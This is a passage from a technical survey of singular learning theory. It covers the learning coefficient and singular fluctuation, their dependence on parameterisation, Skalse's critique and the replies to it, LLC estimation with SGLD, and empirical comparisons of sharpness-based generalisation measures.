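The term λ/n is the difference between the loss on new data and the best possible loss. The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on new data and the training loss, and calculating it requires a second quantity, the singular fluctuation ν. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) defines ν using the variance of each training example's log-likelihood when parameters are drawn from the posterior. The sum of these variances over the training set is the functional variance, and ν is half its average value in the limit of many examples.

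For an ordinary Bayesian posterior, the average losses relative to the best possible loss are

- λ/n on new data
- (λ − 2ν)/n on the training data.

The gap between them is 2ν/n, which does not contain λ. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν are both d/2, so the gap is d/n, as in Akaike's criterion (Section 5). In a singular model, λ and ν can differ, and then λ alone does not give the generalisation gap, even for Bayesian predictions.

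The functional variance is also easier to estimate than λ, because we can calculate it from the training data and samples from the posterior. If we divide it by n and add the result to the training loss, we get Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). The average WAIC equals the average loss on new data, up to terms smaller than 1/n.

Yamada and Watanabe state that both λ and ν are invariant if we write w = g(w′) and multiply the prior density by the volume factor of g. ν is invariant because this change leaves the posterior distribution over functions the same, and the functional variance depends only on that distribution and the data. The functional variance is therefore exactly the same for any number of examples, whereas V(ε) is not the same at any particular ε.

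ν is less robust than λ in that it can depend on the prior even when the prior is positive everywhere. Suppose a network computes a·f_b(x), where b selects one of many nonzero functions, and the true function is zero. Every b is then optimal when a = 0, and λ = 1/2. If the prior puts nearly all its weight close to one value of b, the network behaves like a model with one parameter, and ν is close to 1/2. If the prior spreads over values of b that give very different functions, the posterior can vary in more ways and ν is larger. Changing coordinates and then choosing a new uniform prior could therefore alter ν but not λ. Unlike λ, ν also depends on the temperature of the posterior, which sets how strongly the data influence it.

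Researchers know much less about the geometry of ν. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) calls its relation to singularity theory unknown, and *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) still describes its geometrical meaning that way. Yamada and Watanabe found the first exact values in a singular case. They consider models in which K behaves like a sum of g squared terms, each of which is a product of separate parameters, and prove that

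λ = ν = g/2 and m = d − g + 1.

For K = ½a²b², g is 1 and d is 2, so λ = ν = 1/2 and m = 2. The model ax² + b·tanh(cx) also qualifies, with g = 2 and d = 3, so λ = ν = 1 and m = 2. It no longer qualifies if ax replaces ax², because its two terms can then approximate each other.

### Description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description length depends on the coordinates (Section 2). *Compressibility Measures Complexity* keeps their idea but asks how the message length grows with the amount of data. Its main theorem concerns two-part codes, in which a sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with that model. For n independent examples from a distribution that the model can represent, some two-part code has an average excess length of the same form as the free energy:

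λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The excess is relative to a code based on the true distribution. The construction works like this:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. They give each listed distribution a code whose length is the logarithm of the total parameter volume divided by the volume of parameters that come within ε of it. Distributions that occupy more volume get shorter codes.
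3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, transmits the nearest one on the list, and uses it to encode the data.
4. They choose ε proportional to 1/n. A finer list would lengthen the first part of the message without shortening the second part by much, because the best fit is itself only accurate to about 1/n. A coarser list would cost more in the second part than it saved in the first.

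By the volume law, the first part then has length −log V(1/n), up to a constant. The choice of coordinates still affects the code, because it changes which distributions occupy more volume. But for a fixed model it changes the length by only a bounded number of bits, while λ log n keeps growing. The theorem therefore concerns very large n. As in the example with a million parameters, the bounded part can be far larger than λ log n for any realistic dataset.

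The proof also assumes a finite set of possible outcomes and a minimum probability for each. Text fits the independence assumption poorly, but the paper suggests treating each stretch of text the size of the model's context window as one example.

### Compression experiments

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* then examines whether the LLC predicts how far one can compress real language models. The researchers used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints saved during training. They compressed the models by quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5, and compared it with an estimate of the LLC obtained by sampling.

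Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed more values. Over large parts of training the relationship was close to a straight line, with R² of at least 0.98 (a perfect line would give 1), although the fits left out some checkpoints. The results for other kinds of compression were less regular:

- When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less compression, but for the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training.
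- Models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size for every weight, the pattern was less clear.
- When they removed attention heads at random and retrained the model, the loss curves were too uneven for a comparison with the LLC.

The correlation in the quantisation experiment is strong, but most of the comparisons are between checkpoints from the same training run. The estimated LLC and the number of values required both rise during training. The paper reports that plotting this number against the training step gives curves of a similar shape. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training might therefore correlate with compressibility too.

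The theoretical link between quantisation and λ is also informal. The paper argues that rounding is safe when a small cube around the weights, with sides equal to the rounding interval, has no more volume than the region of low loss. This leads to a requirement of about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. But a cube can have less volume than a region and still not fit inside it. In the running example with ε = 0.0001, the volume condition allows a square with sides of about 0.1. If we centre this square on (1, 1), one corner is (1.05, 1.05), where the loss is 0.005, about fifty times the tolerance. For a cube to fit in the strip, its sides have to shrink in proportion to √ε, which requires ½·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The formula gives only half as many, because λ/d is 1/4.

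The numbers for real models do not match the formula either. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds. For a model with 70 million weights, an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about four millionths of a bit per weight. The formula also makes the number of bits proportional to λ, but the experiment found a linear relationship between λ and the number of rounding values, whose logarithm is the number of bits. The experiments are therefore evidence that estimated LLCs track compressibility during training, but they do not confirm the formula.

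## Where does the invariance of the learning coefficient stop?

The proof in the previous section covers smooth invertible maps and concerns the exact λ in the limit of zero tolerance. If we generate the same functions through a map without a smooth inverse, λ can change. With a finite amount of data, terms that depend on the coordinates can outweigh the term that contains λ. The standard estimator of λ also uses Euclidean distance between weights, so its results depend on the coordinates.

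### The same mixtures with a different λ

Lau and colleagues use the mixture from Section 1 to show that λ can change. The model is

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1.

Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the average squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 2. If f₂ is the true function, then K = w¹⁶, and the parameters with K below ε fill an interval of width ε^(1/16). If f₁ is the true function, then K = (1 − w⁸)², which is about 64(1 − w)² near w = 1, and the interval has a width of about √ε/8. So λ is 1/16 at f₂ and 1/2 at f₁. When ε is 0.0001, K is below ε for 56% of all values of w if f₂ is the true function, but for only 0.13% if f₁ is.

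If we train the proportion u = w⁸ directly, K becomes u² when f₂ is true and (1 − u)² when f₁ is true. In both cases, K is below ε on an interval of width √ε, so λ is 1/2, although the model contains the same mixtures as before.

The zeta function shows where the difference comes from. If f₂ is true, we can calculate it in three ways:

- With a uniform prior on w, it is ∫w^(16z) dw = 1/(16z + 1), so λ = 1/16.
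- With a uniform prior on u, it is ∫u^(2z) du = 1/(2z + 1), so λ = 1/2.
- If we use u but carry the uniform prior on w along, the density of u is ⅛·u^(−7/8). The integral is then ∫u^(2z)·⅛·u^(−7/8) du = 1/(16z + 1), and λ is 1/16 again.

A prior whose density stays between two positive constants near the minimum cannot affect λ (Section 7), but the density ⅛·u^(−7/8) is infinite at u = 0. To keep λ the same, we have to give every mixture the same probability as before. P(f) had to meet the same condition in Section 6.

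### When a new parameter map leaves λ alone

Many changes of parameter map preserve λ. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) prove a sufficient condition in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Suppose φ sends the old parameters to the new ones without changing the function, and its matrix of derivatives at the minimum has full rank, so that small changes of the old parameters can move the new ones in every direction. Then λ is the same in both descriptions. Near such a minimum, we can choose coordinates in which φ drops some of the parameters. The loss does not depend on the dropped ones, so integrating over them multiplies the volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants.

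In the running example, φ sends (a, b) to the slope c = ab, and its derivatives are b and a. These are both zero only at the origin, so λ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1, as it is for c. In the mixture model, the derivative of w⁸ is 8 at w = 1 and 0 at w = 0, so the theorem covers f₁ but not f₂. λ can also stay the same when the condition fails. If the right answer is zero and the network has no ReLU, the derivatives vanish at the origin, but λ is still 1/2 and only the multiplicity changes, rising from 1 to 2.

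Writing a matrix as a product can lower λ. One example is linear maps from two inputs to two outputs, where the true map is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. For a single 2×2 matrix W, K is half the sum of the four squared entries, so λ = 4/2 = 2. If we write W as W₂W₁, Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks, which Lau and colleagues reproduce, gives λ = 3/2.

We can see the reason at the point where W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and W₂ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their product is zero. To first order, small changes to W₁ and W₂ can alter only three of the product's four entries, and near this point the fourth entry is zero whenever the other three are. The loss therefore rises in only three independent directions, and λ = 3/2. At the point where W₁ is zero and W₂ is the identity matrix, small changes to W₁ can alter all four entries, so λ = 2.

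Both points compute the zero map in the same network. They have the same generalisation gap but different LLCs, and no symmetry relates the two points. The LLC therefore fails the strict requirement of Section 2 even when the parameter map is fixed. A law under which the gap always grows with the LLC would be false for this network.

### Skalse's objection

If λ depends on the parameter map, a preference for low λ need not be a preference for simple functions. Joar Skalse, a researcher who had worked on why neural networks generalise, made this objection in 2023. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues as follows:

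1. To understand how a learning machine generalises, we have to know which functions it prefers among those that fit the data.
2. For a Bayesian learner, the prior and the parameter map determine this preference.
3. The general theorems of singular learning theory hold for almost any prior and any analytic parameter map.
4. They therefore cannot explain why neural networks in particular prefer functions that generalise.

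The theorem on Bayesian error guarantees good predictions eventually. But Skalse calls it "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the guarantee is relative to the prior that the model implies. The guarantee is useful only if this prior suits the problems we face.

Skalse illustrates the objection with a 15-parameter model of polynomials,

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃·x + θ₄θ₅θ₆·x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀·x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅·x⁴.

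The functions 1 and x⁴ both fit the data point (1, 1). Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the model will therefore tend to learn x⁴.

This example doesn't seem to work. If the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, K behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each error involves different parameters and contributes 1/2 to λ, whether the true coefficient is 0 or 1. So λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, which gives the simpler function a small advantage. If there is only the single data point, λ is 1/2 at every exact fit, because changing θ₁ is always enough to change the prediction.

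The mixture model does illustrate Skalse's point. Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. The lookup table has a much higher Kolmogorov complexity, but its λ is only 1/16. With 10,000 examples, the λ log n term of the free energy is 0.6 nats for the lookup table and 4.6 nats for the identity.

### The reply

Lau and colleagues constructed the mixture model partly in response to Skalse, whose main point they accept. They distinguish complexity for a particular model from complexity that does not depend on any model, and classify the LLC as the first kind. It measures how much information it takes to steer this model towards a given set of weights. They agree that it would be tautological to explain why networks learn simple functions by appealing only to a bias towards low LLC.

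They also suggest that the mixture model is contrived. Its parameter only interpolates between two functions chosen in advance, whereas the weights of a neural network define an algorithm, more like source code. They conjecture, without proof, that the LLC of neural networks might therefore reflect a complexity that does not depend on the model.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects to the third step of the argument. Foré argues that Skalse's counterexample relies on an unusual parameter map, and that it could change λ only because the theory takes the map into account. He is right about λ, which we calculate from the map. But the theory does not specify what the maps of real networks are like, which is all Skalse's conclusion requires.

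In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, separates the question of how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on natural data. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit and about treating gradient descent as Bayesian, but says existing results are far from answering the second. Skalse replies that this was exactly the criticism, and also expects low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks. They still disagree, mostly about where to look for an explanation. Skalse would study the parameter map directly, for instance through P(f), while Murfet sees value in reducing the problem to why networks have low λ on natural data.

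### How much data is enough?

Skalse also objects that the theory describes the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains generalisation. For a finite number of examples n, the bounded term in the free energy matters too, and it changes if we switch to new coordinates and put a uniform prior on those instead.

Solutions A and B from Section 7 have the same loss and LLCs of 10 and 12. With 10,000 examples, the λ log n term is 18.4 nats lower for A than for B. Suppose that the loss near A rises quadratically in 20 directions, and that we switch to coordinates in which each of these curvatures is ten times larger, with a prior that is uniform in them. By Laplace's approximation, each direction adds ½ log 10 to the free energy of A, or 23.0 nats in total. If the bounded terms were equal before, B is now about 100 times more probable than A. The LLCs have not changed, but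 A is now more probable than B only above 100,000 examples.

The most singular points can also take a very long time to dominate. In the running example without a ReLU and with a target of zero, the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. If a and b range from −1 to 1, the square where both are within 0.1 of zero contains 18% of the low-loss area at a tolerance of 0.00005. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of a million raises that share to only 63%. Since the tolerance plays the role of 1/n, the two tolerances correspond to about 20,000 and 20 billion examples. The crossing has the same λ as the rest of the lines and differs only in its higher multiplicity. A difference in λ takes effect faster.

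### A learning coefficient at a finite scale

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) want to count how many parameters a trained network really uses. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they raise three objections to using the LLC for this.

- Unless the network has reached the best possible loss, nearby weights can have the same loss but compute different functions. The LLC then counts changes of function as if they were redundant parameters.
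- The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and researchers often stop training before a network reaches one.
- The limit of zero tolerance detects only exact redundancy. A real network may contain an algorithm plus some noise, and two networks that differ only in the noise should count as the same.

To address the first two problems, they replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original over the training inputs. This loss is zero at the original weights, so those weights are always a minimum, and it stays zero only where the outputs on all training inputs stay the same. The LLC of the behavioural loss is at least as high as the ordinary LLC.

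For the third problem they do not take the limit. They define

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which is the local exponent of the volume law at tolerance ε, and they call 2λ(ε) for the behavioural loss the effective parameter count. Their toy example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small constant c. When ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V is about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about 1/4. When ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V is about 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is about 1/2. If c is 0.1, the change happens around ε = 0.0001. The ordinary λ is 1/2, however small c is, so with a limited amount of data it describes a regime that the network never reaches.

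Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of ε as an open problem and suggest that it depends on the question being studied. For example, if someone trains several networks from different random starts, ε could match the typical variation between them.

There is also a price in invariance. A linear change of coordinates multiplies V by a constant, which drops out of the derivative of log V, so λ(ε) stays the same. A nonlinear change can alter it a great deal. Return to the mixture model, but let the proportion of f₁ be

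p = (w⁸ + 0.001w)/1.001.

The extra term keeps the slope of the map from w to p positive at zero, so the map is a true coordinate change and the ordinary λ at f₂ is 1/2 in both coordinates. The table shows λ(ε) at f₂.

| Tolerance ε | Trained on p | Trained on w |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0.066 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.096 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 10,000 examples, the model in w behaves almost exactly like the original mixture model, where λ is 1/16. The distinction between a coordinate change and a change of parameter map is exact in theory, but detecting it here would take millions of examples. We could make λ(ε) invariant by measuring volume with a prior that we transform along with the coordinates. We would then have to justify the choice of prior, much as we had to justify the metric in Section 5.

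### The estimator

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large nonlinear network of the kind used in practice, so researchers estimate it. The method rests on the volume law. Suppose we draw weights near a minimum w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)), where L_n is the training loss and β sets how strongly the loss matters. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the excess loss t has a density proportional to t^(λ−1)·exp(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution, and its average is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ:

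λ̂ = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Watanabe proved that this choice of β gives the right answer on average as n grows, even though the training loss differs from the population loss.

The samples also have to stay near w*. Lau and colleagues add a Gaussian term, so that the density becomes proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The strength γ controls how firmly this term holds the samples near w*. They conjecture that the estimate still converges to the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

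The Gaussian term uses the ordinary Euclidean distance between weights, which depends on the coordinates. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures hᵢ, we can work out its effect exactly. Along direction i the samples have variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ), so the average excess loss is half of hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ).

In theory every direction with positive curvature contributes 1/2. The table shows what each contributes to the estimate when γ = 1.

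| Curvature | n = 10⁴ | n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻² | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The estimator works like the numerical rank in Section 3, but with a gradual cutoff around a curvature of γ/(nβ). In that section, a change of units raised a curvature from 10⁻⁴ to 1. The same change raises that curvature's contribution to the estimate from 0.05 to 0.50.

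Rescaling a unit can have the same effect. A linear unit with three incoming weights (1, 0, 0), an outgoing weight of 1, and uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 has an LLC of 3/2. With n = 10⁴ and γ = 1, the formula gives 1.50. If we multiply the incoming weights by 100 and divide the outgoing weight by 100, the function and the LLC stay the same, but two of the three curvatures fall to 10⁻⁴ and the formula gives 0.60.

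Researchers often choose settings by trial. For small transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01 after a calibration sweep. With β = 1/log n, nβ = 30 would correspond to a dataset of only about 150 examples. At this setting, a learning coefficient estimate of 30 means the loss rises by 1 on average during sampling. A rise that large is far from the limit of zero tolerance, so such estimates are closer to λ(ε) than to λ.

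### Sampling and the rescaling test

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by

(s/2)·(−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)) + random noise of variance s,

where s is the step size and L_m is the loss on a small batch of data. The first part pulls the weights towards low loss and towards w*, and the noise pushes them away. After the average loss has levelled off, they start to record it.

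This procedure has the same problem as gradient descent in Section 2, which is that one step size has to suit every direction. If the step size is too large for the sharpest direction, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. A step size small enough to avoid this may barely move the weights in the flat directions, which makes the estimate too low. Rescaling a network makes the directions differ more in sharpness, which worsens the problem.

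Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. Their estimates of the local learning coefficient stayed constant up to statistical error.

However, Furman and Lau gave each layer its own step size, using a matrix that they set by hand from the known rescaling factor. Without this matrix, the steps would have had to be impractically small. The test therefore shows that the estimate can be invariant if the sampler receives the right scale for each layer, but not that it is invariant under the ordinary procedure, which uses one step size for all weights. They acknowledge that in practice nobody knows these factors and the sampler has to learn them.

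A matrix of step sizes also cannot remove the effect of γ. It changes how fast the weights move, but an accurate sampler still draws from the same distribution, which includes the Gaussian term. In the linear unit example, perfect sampling would still give 0.60 after the rescaling. Reducing γ to 0.0001 would help, since the formula then gives 1.50 both before and after the rescaling, but a more extreme rescaling would bring the problem back.

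### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks, which multiply their weight matrices together, are the largest networks for which Aoyagi's formula gives λ exactly. Lau and colleagues, as well as Furman and Lau, randomly generated hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and compared their estimates of λ with the formula. The estimates closely matched the formula at all sizes. They also matched when the researchers estimated λ at minima found by training rather than at the weights that generated the data.

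These results are good evidence that the method can work at scale, with some qualifications. The researchers tuned the step size and number of steps separately for each range of network sizes, and they left out runs that diverged. The formula also gives the smallest LLC among the optimal weights, while the estimates came from randomly generated optimal weights. For the product of two 2×2 matrices, for instance, the formula gives 3/2, but some optimal weights have an LLC of 2. An estimate that matches the formula could therefore be too low for the weights used.

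Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by building deep linear networks with weights whose exact LLC they could calculate. They included both the most degenerate optimal weights and more typical ones. The networks had up to about 100 million parameters for the most degenerate weights, but only up to about 10,000 for typical weights, because their LLC is much harder to calculate.

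They compared five samplers. Each could give estimates that were accurate on average at some step size, but a large share of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it was most accurate. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks in the right order more often. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a sampler of this type for the language models in the previous section.

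The errors depended on the kind of minimum. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical weights but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical weights. The LLC is supposed to measure degeneracy, so if the bias changes with degeneracy, an estimated difference between two minima is partly a difference in bias.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain why SGLD has no guarantee of accuracy. Existing proofs that it converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can grow. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, and its gradient grows faster than the proofs allow. Older results show that simple Langevin sampling diverges in such cases if it runs for long enough. The success of short runs near a minimum is still unexplained.

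There are fewer checks for nonlinear networks. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is evidence that SGLD samples accurately, but both methods could be estimating something other than the true LLC. Furman and Lau say that this can't be settled until someone derives exact values for nonlinear networks.

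Cullen and colleagues have since derived one for networks with a single hidden layer and squared activations, trained on addition modulo a prime p. With k hidden units and under assumptions about typical solutions, they find

λ = ½k(3p − 1).

The network has 3pk parameters, so the formula subtracts one parameter per hidden unit, which rescaling makes redundant. For p = 53 and k = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, while half the parameter count is 81,408. Their estimates rose linearly with both p and k, as the formula predicts. They did not treat the absolute values as a test, because these depended too much on the sampler's settings.

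### How much the settings matter

Cullen and colleagues measured this dependence by estimating the LLC of one trained network many times with different values of γ and different step sizes. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and fell on a straight line when plotted against γ on a logarithmic scale. Cullen and colleagues conclude that one should compare estimates only if they use the same settings.

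Lau and colleagues follow this rule for networks whose learning coefficients are unknown, and interpret only the differences between estimates. But equal settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. The two versions of the linear unit above have the same n, β and γ, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5. Networks with the same architecture and similar training probably differ much less in scale than these two versions do. Differences in scale are more likely to distort comparisons between architectures, or between networks with different weight decay.

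During training, before the network reaches a minimum, the estimate of the learning coefficient can be negative because the samples can drift to a lower loss than that of the starting weights. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates this effect for a linear loss. If the gradient has length g, the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ, which is −118 when n = 10⁴, γ = 1 and g is only 0.01.

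Cai uses a method by Imai that does not need the loss at the starting weights. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss also gives λ. But the random choice of batches adds variance, which Cai measures by evaluating several batches at the same weights, and then subtracts. In small networks trained on MNIST, this batch variance made up 77.5% of the total after 40 passes through the training data (epoch 40). From there to epoch 100, the uncorrected estimates of λ fell in all five training runs, while the corrected ones reached a low point and then rose.

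The variance method's estimate still depends on γ and on the slope. For the pure slope it gives +118, where the standard estimator gives −118, and neither is a learning coefficient. Cai therefore treats the width of the Gaussian as part of what the method measures.

The sampler may also fail to detect rare features of the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) compares two SGLD runs with the same random noise, one using the true data distribution and the other a truncated version. If the gradients under the two distributions are nearly the same in the region the sampler visits, the runs stay close with high probability. The estimate may then describe the truncated distribution better than the true one, and the two can have different values of λ.

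## Do invariant measures predict generalisation better?

Invariant measures often predict generalisation a little better than similar measures that are not invariant, but several predict it worse than ordinary sharpness does. Adaptive sharpness hardly predicts the test error of transformers.

To find out whether invariance helps, we need to compare an invariant measure with a non-invariant counterpart on the same networks. These networks should differ in several training settings. If only the learning rate varies, it may change both the measure and the generalisation gap, and then any measure that changes with the learning rate will look like a good predictor.

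Training can leave two networks with different hidden scalings, so invariance under rescaling could make their values easier to compare. But researchers nearly always compute every measure in the ordinary weights, and as long as they do, invariance under coordinate changes cannot affect the ranking. If a coordinate-invariant measure still predicts generalisation better, the reason must be something else, such as the metric it uses.

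### A comparison on thousands of networks

The largest comparison is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, which tested over 40 measures. Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training every network at the same loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict the generalisation gap. Including repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

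One of their statistics is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Random guessing gives 0, and a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the right order. The other statistic, Ψ, is calculated by averaging τ over groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaging the results for the seven settings. Ψ guards against rewarding a measure that merely tracks one setting. For example, a measure that depended only on each network's depth would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of 0.11.

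The study contains three useful pairs of measures. For sharpness, Jiang and colleagues found the largest change to the weights that kept the training error at or below 10%, and took its inverse. One version uses the same scale of change for every weight, while the other makes the change proportional to each weight's size, so that the measure is at least nearly invariant under rescaling.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 τ | CIFAR-10 Ψ | SVHN τ | SVHN Ψ |
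|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, equal changes | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Worst-case sharpness, proportional changes | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average-case sharpness, equal changes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average-case sharpness, proportional changes | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

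Worst-case sharpness predicts generalisation better with proportional changes on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the share of pairs it orders correctly rises from 70% to 74%. About 60% of the improvement in Ψ comes from dropout, where τ rises from −0.33 to 0.15.

The results for average-case sharpness are mixed. On CIFAR-10, proportional changes raise τ from 0.20 to 0.90 when depth varies but lower it from 0.61 to 0.15 when weight decay varies, and Ψ falls slightly. The overall τ on SVHN is hard to interpret because ranking the networks by depth alone gives a τ of 0.62, higher than any measure in the table.

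The comparison may understate the benefit of invariance. Jiang and colleagues merged each batch normalisation step into the preceding weights before computing any measure. The merged weights don't depend on the scale of the original ones, so merging removed one rescaling symmetry for all the measures, including the non-invariant ones.

Even the best of these measures explains little once some training settings are known. Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much a measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, given up to two of their training settings. In the least favourable case, the reduction is 5.4% for worst-case sharpness with proportional changes and 2.6% for the version with equal changes.

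### Invariant measures that predict badly

The path norm does much better than the sum of squared weights, as we would expect if invariance helps. But the Fisher–Rao norm is also invariant under rescaling, and on CIFAR-10 its τ is only 0.08, about the same as that of the sum of squared weights. Its Ψ is 0.15, half that of the path norm, and it ranks networks of different depths mostly in the wrong order.

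How a measure changes with depth can matter more than its symmetries. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms is invariant when we rescale whole layers, but its τ is −0.91 when only depth varies and −0.30 overall. Jiang and colleagues tested a variant that adjusts for the number of layers. It has the same scores for the other six settings, but its τ is +0.91 for depth and 0.42 overall.

Proportional changes can also fail when they are part of a larger formula. A PAC-Bayes bound based on worst-case sharpness has a τ of 0.40 with equal changes and −0.16 with proportional ones. The proportional version scores exactly the same as the parameter count when depth varies (−0.909) and when width varies (−0.171), probably because a term that grows with the number of weights dominates the bound. In this study, networks with more parameters tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, so such a term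 pushes the ranking in the wrong direction.

Using only the network's outputs does not help much either. On CIFAR-10, the inverse of the margin has a τ and a Ψ of 0.12. The size of the gradient with respect to the input, which is closely related to geometric complexity, has a τ of 0.64 on SVHN, but its Ψ is 0.22, and depth alone already has a τ of 0.62.

### Transformers and fine-tuned models

These networks were small by later standards, and none was a transformer. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They tested whether it correlates with test error, and also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only models with the same architecture and used worst-case sharpness in most of the main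 tests.

- **ImageNet.** The first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch with different data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative, so in some tests the flattest models had the highest error.
- **CLIP.** The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with random settings. Sharpness did not identify the models with the lowest test error. On sketches and other unusual images, sharper models did better.
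- **BERT.** The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seeds. On a harder test of the same skill, some had an error of 45% and others 95%, but the correlation with sharpness was never above 0.04.

The BERT result is informative because no training setting varied, so sharpness could reflect only differences between the finished networks. It predicted almost nothing about how well they generalised.

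The ImageNet result might be explained by the models not having reached a minimum. Worst-case sharpness then mostly measures the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness, including standard and adaptive ones. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalised the network's outputs. For the vision transformers, it was −0.68 without normalisation. They report similar conclusions for the other definitions, so in these experiments neither the invariant measures nor the standard ones predicted test error reliably.

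The transformer results are also limited because adaptive sharpness is invariant to rescaling of the query and key weights but not to their mixing by other invertible matrices (Section 4). Its failure on transformers therefore does not rule out measures that are invariant to the whole symmetry, such as geodesic sharpness. This missing invariance cannot explain the poor result for the ResNets, which have no attention layers.

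### Why the correlation can reverse

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. The correlation disappeared when they combined ResNets with different augmentation settings, because augmentation changed the test error without a corresponding change in sharpness.

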